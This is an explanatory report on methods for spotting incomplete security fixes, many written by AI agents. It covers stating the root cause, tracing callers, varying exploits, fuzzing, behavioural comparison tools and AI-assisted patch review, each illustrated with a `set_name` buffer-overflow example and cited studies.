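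TrendAI found 4,459 LiteLLM installations publicly reachable over the internet. About 2,900 of them (65%) ran a version older than the update, though some may have been too old to contain the flaw, which first appeared in version 1.74.2. The other 1,560 or so had the update or a newer version, but TrendAI says the update did not fully protect the systems that ran it. Slow updating may therefore have left more systems exposed than the faulty fix did. The original flaw is on the US government's list of vulnerabilities known to be exploited, and TrendAI's decoy systems recorded attempts to use it to steal logins for cloud services.

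## Which checks help a reviewer recognise a bad fix?

Attacking the patched program in new ways exposes many bad fixes that block the original proof of concept. The evidence is fairly strong but comes from automated systems. For most of the checks below, researchers have measured how many flaws the check finds, not whether reviewers who use it accept fewer bad fixes.

The checks range from reading the code to running it. The table applies each one to the three bad fixes for `set_name`. One fix enlarged the buffer to 64 bytes, another checked the length only in `signup()`, and the third checked it in `set_name` but freed the old name.

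| Check | Larger buffer | Check only in `signup()` | Check that frees the old name | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the root cause first | Exposes it | Raises a doubt | Misses it | People, but on other tasks |
| Find every route to the flawed operation | Exposes it if the reviewer traces `len` | Exposes it | Exposes it only with a search for `u->name` | Individual cases |
| Vary the proof of concept | Exposes it with 64 bytes | Exposes it with a profile import | Exposes it with two imports to one account | Automated systems |
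| Fuzz the sign-up form | Exposes it | Misses it | Misses it | Automated systems |
| Test legitimate behaviour | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Automated systems |
| Compare several fixes | Depends on the others | Depends on the others | Depends on the others | An AI selector |

Giving reviewers a list of these checks may not be enough, since checklists added no significant gain in Braz and colleagues' experiment. But those checklists told people what to look for, while most of these checks give reviewers new information.

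### State the root cause before reading the fix

Wang and colleagues describe expert review as two steps. The reviewer works out the root cause from the crash report and the behaviour of the proof of concept, then judges whether the patch fixes that cause or only guards the place where the program crashed. They say this judgment is usually reliable but slow.

For `set_name`, the reviewer might write that the function copies `len` bytes into a 16-byte block and nothing limits `len`. The larger buffer fails this test because `len` still has no limit. The check in `signup()` leaves `set_name` unchanged, so the reviewer should ask what else calls it. The check that frees the old name passes this test because it limits `len`.

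A fuller list of requirements would catch that fix too. For example, no caller should be able to make the function write past the block, names of up to 15 bytes should still work, and a rejected name should leave the record unchanged. A person used to memory errors would probably think of the last requirement, but others may not.

Two findings support having reviewers write down what a fix must do before they look at it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI vulnerability auditors, cites research in which people relied less on bad AI advice if they had to make their own decision before seeing it. That research was not about security patches. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that people who rate patches often disagree unless they share a list of criteria for each bug. Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, but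 if they disagree about what a fix must do, they can't all be judging it correctly.

Writing down the wrong cause can make a reviewer more likely to approve a bad fix. In the mruby case, a reviewer who wrote that the virtual machine reads an argument as an array without checking its type would have approved the agent's type check. To find the real cause, the reviewer had to ask how an ordinary value ended up where the machine expected an array, and trace it back to the compiler.

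### Find every route to the flawed operation

A reviewer who searches for callers of `set_name` will find `import_profile()` and see that the fix guarding only `signup()` is incomplete. If the reviewer also traces `len` back through each caller, they will see that enlarging the buffer is not enough either, because an attacker chooses the length in both cases.

Neither search reveals the use-after-free. To find it, the reviewer has to look up every use of `u->name`, because the fix changed what that pointer refers to. The search should therefore cover whatever the fix frees, moves or redefines, as well as the operation in the vulnerability report.

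The flawed code may also exist in more than one copy. Mongoose, a web server library in the AI Cyber Challenge, combines its source files into one large file. Markers in the combined file made the crash report list the original files. Zhang and colleagues found that agents repaired the originals and missed the combined file. A search for the flawed function's name would probably have found both copies.

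A reviewer can take the mistake that a fix corrects and look for it elsewhere in the same function. In shadowsocks, a proxy program, one long function that parses JSON had five buffer overflows of the same kind. Three of the contest systems fixed overflows for which they had no exploit, in some cases because they had recognised the pattern and repaired every instance together. This is one example involving automated systems, so it doesn't show how often such a search finds instances that a fix missed.

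### Vary the proof of concept

Before varying the proof of concept, the reviewer needs to know that it still works as a test. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) requires the attack to succeed on the original program, fail after the patch, and succeed again once the patch is removed. This rules out a broken test setup as the reason the attack failed. All 23 patches in the paper's small trial passed, but all three bad fixes for `set_name` would pass too, so the check doesn't show whether a fix is complete.

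The inputs that expose the three bad fixes vary the length of the name, the route it takes and the state of the account. The account's state is the least obvious of these. Importing an overlong name twice into the same existing account makes the program free the same memory twice, which AddressSanitizer reports.

A reviewer who replays an attack only once on a patched program can wrongly conclude that the fix works. One flaw in systemd caused a crash only on the second execution, and Zhang and colleagues found that contest systems that ran an exploit only once discarded valid ones.

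Shen and colleagues measured how much automated checks improve when they include related crashing inputs. The added inputs cut the pass rates of the three strongest agents from more than 97% to between 75% and 82%, and exposed 54% of Claude Code's wrong fixes and 41% of Codex's. Biolo and colleagues use the same principle in their ghost tests, but to score participants rather than to help them.

#### Letting an AI agent attack each fix

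P2Patch, a system built by Iranmanesh and colleagues, automates this kind of attack. One agent writes an exploit and another writes a patch that blocks it. The attacking agent then looks for a different way to exploit the same vulnerability in the patched program. If it finds one, all later patches must block that exploit too. The cycle repeats up to four times.

In the `set_name` example, the first exploit would enter a 40-byte name in the sign-up form, and the patching agent might add the check to `signup()`. The attacking agent might then upload a profile with a 40-byte name. If that caused an overflow, the final patch would have to block both attacks, which would make a fix in `set_name` itself more likely.

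The researchers tried this on 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java programs, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. In 41 runs, the attacking agent broke a patch that had blocked its original exploit. It found 68 such bypasses in total. The chance of finding another did not fall in later rounds, though few runs got that far. Some of the 68 may be variants of the same attack, because the software rejected only exact repeats.

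Iranmanesh and colleagues scored P2Patch on hidden exploits. It blocked an average of 84.7% of the attacks that the official fixes block, compared with 78.1% for an agent that wrote one patch from the vulnerability report alone. P2Patch did better on 17 vulnerabilities, worse on 3 and the same on 81. On the 40 vulnerabilities where the official fix had left a gap, P2Patch blocked 62.5% of the remaining attacks and the single-patch agent blocked 42.1%. P2Patch cost an average of $2.09 per vulnerability, compared with $0.45 for the single-patch agent.

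Two human reviewers also read the 99 patches that reached them, without knowing which model or configuration had produced each one, and rejected only one. The published counts imply that 22 of the 98 they accepted still left open at least one attack that the official fix blocks. The reviewers' instructions covered broken features, weakened checks and new security risks, but not whether other attacks still worked, so this is not a fair measure of how often reviewers miss incomplete fixes. It does suggest that reviewers need to check explicitly whether other attacks still work.

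A successful bypass is excellent evidence that a fix is bad, because any reviewer can run it and see the result. An agent's failure to find a bypass is much weaker evidence that the fix is good. Iranmanesh and colleagues say it means only that the agent found nothing within its budget, and four of their runs were still finding bypasses when the budget ran out.

### Fuzz the patched program

Fuzzing the sign-up form exposes only the larger buffer. A fuzzer that imports profiles would also expose the unguarded route, and could find the use-after-free if it reused the same account across imports. The reviewer therefore needs to find the routes before choosing what to fuzz.

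A clean fuzzing run is more reassuring if the fuzzer could have found the original flaw. Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing on the contest's 63 vulnerabilities, for up to six hours per harness on 16 processor cores, and combined the results of three runs. They found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where programs often expect highly structured input. A clean run is therefore probably weak evidence that a Java fix works.

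The fuzzer also needs the right sanitizer. A flaw in dav1d, a video decoder, was an arithmetic overflow that AddressSanitizer does not report. Finding it required UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, which detects operations that the C language leaves undefined. Another flaw can also stop the fuzzer early. In the contest's version of PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, one easily reached hang repeatedly stopped the fuzzer before it reached deeper flaws.

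#### What the contest systems checked

The finalists' systems combined these checks in different ways, and four of them show how hard it is to tell which ones helped.

| Team | Exploits replayed before submission | Fuzzed the patched program | AI model judged the patch | Patches judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shellphish | Several | Yes, for five minutes | Yes | 100% of 11 |
| Team Atlanta | Several | No | Yes | 83.8% of 37 |
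| Trail of Bits | Several | No | No | 79.2% of 24 |
| Fuzzing Brain | Several | Yes | Only patches written without an exploit | 23.3% of 60 |

Zhang and colleagues note that the more accurate systems used several exploits, fuzzing after the patch, or a model that reviewed its own work. But Fuzzing Brain used all three and had the lowest accuracy. They think its bursts of invalid submissions probably came from generating patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates.

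They are also cautious about Shellphish's perfect score, which they think reflects strict filtering and the particular challenges it patched. Accuracy counts only the patches a team submitted. A filter that discards 20 bad patches and 10 good ones raises accuracy, but leaves unfixed the flaws that the 10 good ones would have fixed. Nobody has run the systems with one check switched off at a time, so we can't tell from the contest how much fuzzing or extra exploits contributed.

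### Test legitimate behaviour

Fuzzing and replaying exploits can confirm that a fix stops an attack, but Li and colleagues point out that these checks can't guarantee that the program still does what it should. Testing ordinary behaviour finds fixes that break a feature, which were the largest group of Team Atlanta's wrong patches.

Testing whether normal behaviour still works misses all three bad fixes for `set_name`, because none of them breaks an ordinary feature. It would catch a different mistake, such as the agent putting the length check in the right place but writing `len >= 15` instead of `len > 15`. The attack then fails and shorter names still work, but the program rejects a 15-byte name that it used to store correctly.

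The project's own tests may not include a 15-byte name. *DEEPDIFF* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) supplies such inputs automatically. An AI model proposes harmless inputs that reach the changed code, and the tool runs them through the old and new programs and compares the values each one writes. It treats the vulnerable program's behaviour as correct on any input that does not crash it, so a reviewer doesn't need a correct fix for comparison, as they would with Meta's tests or those of Shen and colleagues.

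One example comes from OpenSC, software for smart cards. The program converted a name to a number and used the number as an index without checking that it was in range. A bad patch added the range check but reversed the test for a successful conversion, so it rejected every valid name. The patch stopped the crash and passed the existing tests. A reviewer can find the problem by running both versions on any valid name, because the old program creates a file for that name and the patched one does not.

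Sarker and Lahiri tested the tool on 385 patches that stopped the reported crash, of which 251 were wrong. Running harmless inputs through the patched program and watching for crashes identified 6% of the wrong patches. Comparing the behaviour of the original and patched programs identified 64%, but also flagged 18% of the correct patches. Requiring the AI model to describe a specific visible difference reduced false alarms to 13% and detection to 62%.

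At those rates, a larger share of warnings would be false alarms in a queue with fewer bad fixes. If 200 of 1,000 patches were wrong, the standard version would flag 128 wrong patches and 144 correct ones, so more than half of its warnings would be false alarms. Many false alarms come from changes the developers intended, such as rejecting an input that the old program should not have accepted. The tool gives the reviewer the input and the difference in behaviour, and the reviewer has to decide which program is right.

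The 64% may also be too high for AI-written fixes. Sarker and Lahiri made their wrong patches by altering correct ones, such as by reversing a condition or shifting a limit by one. Such mistakes often change behaviour on ordinary inputs. If an agent guards one route and misses another, behaviour on ordinary inputs stays the same, so the tool would have nothing to report. Sarker and Lahiri did not test whether people judged patches better with the tool's output.

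### Compare several candidate fixes

Seeing the bad fixes side by side makes some of their faults easier to notice. The check that frees the old name differs from the correct fix by one line, so a reviewer who saw both would ask what that line is for. A reviewer who saw the check in `signup()` would also ask why another agent put the same check in `set_name`. But if every candidate guarded only `signup()`, their agreement might make the reviewer more confident in a bad fix.

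Team Atlanta tested this idea with an AI model as the judge. The team took patches from three to ten of its agent configurations, kept those that passed the automated checks, and asked GPT-5.3 Codex to choose the one most likely to be correct. The only guidance it gave the model was a warning that patches that pass the tests may still be wrong.

Across all the vulnerabilities, having the model choose among candidate fixes matched or beat the best individual agent. Where at least one candidate was wrong, the model's choices beat every individual agent for almost every number of candidates, and tied with the best agent when there were seven or eight. Three candidates gave the best results on average, and adding more raised the cost without reliably improving the results.

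The selector had to pick one of the candidate fixes, so it could not help when all of them were wrong. A human reviewer should be free to reject them all. Team Atlanta thinks the method works because a clean repair stands out beside one that suppresses the crash or makes unnecessary changes. That explanation could apply to people too, but it tested only a model.

The closest evidence on people comes from an experiment by Papotti and colleagues, where students who compared several patches chose correct ones somewhat more often than chance. No group judged the patches one at a time, so it is unclear whether seeing them together helped.

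### Where an AI-written review fits in

An AI review can mislead a reviewer by making a false claim or by leaving something out. For example, a review of the `signup()` fix might include the false claim that the new check prevents names longer than 15 bytes from reaching the buffer. A review stating only that sign-up is now safe would be accurate, but a reviewer who relies on it may never search for other callers.

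*Trusting the Tool* reports that studies of automation in other fields have found both kinds of error. In medicine, a systematic review found that people follow incorrect advice from decision-support software, and that the way the advice is presented and the effort needed to check it influence whether they do. Explanations can make people rely on an AI too much, but they reduce that overreliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone.

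Evidence that a reviewer can run is preferable to a written explanation. A reviewer can confirm an exploit found by P2Patch with one command, while checking a written explanation of why a fix is complete may take as long as reviewing the fix. DeepDiff's inputs are also quick to run, though the reviewer still has to decide whether the change in behaviour was intended. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey of security risks in AI-assisted programming, warns that AI reviewers can give plausible justifications for badly calibrated judgments, so a well-written review is poor evidence that a fix is sound.

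An AI model's rejections may deserve more weight than its approvals. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge*, experts corrected an AI-drafted list of requirements for each bug, and a model then used the list to judge 115 patches from repair tools. When the model rejected a patch, the human raters' verdict agreed 94% of the time. But about one in five of its approvals was wrong, even among the roughly 81 patches on which the human raters were unanimous. The paper therefore proposes using the model to discard bad patches before people read the rest.

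After such a filter, the only bad patches the reviewer sees are those the model wrongly accepted, and the model's approval may make them look safer than they are. Similarly, Luo and colleagues send an expert only the patches on which two AI ratings differ, so the expert never sees a bad patch with two favourable ratings. Checking a random sample of the patches not sent to the expert would show roughly how many bad ones are missed.

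The long-term effect of AI tools on reviewers is uncertain. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) analyses practitioners' written opinions, not measured effects, and finds them divided over whether fully automated review improves or harms code security. Some think AI assistance builds reviewers' skills, while others expect people who review less closely to lose their reviewing skills. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding* finds little evidence on how prolonged use of AI coding tools affects experienced engineers' ability to audit security-critical code.

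Until better evidence exists, specialists could write down the root cause and a provisional verdict before opening the AI's review, then check each claim in the review against the code. For the `signup()` fix, they would search for callers regardless of what the AI wrote about them. Recording their final verdict as well would show whether the review had changed their minds. Attacking the fix would then help show whether the change was for the better.
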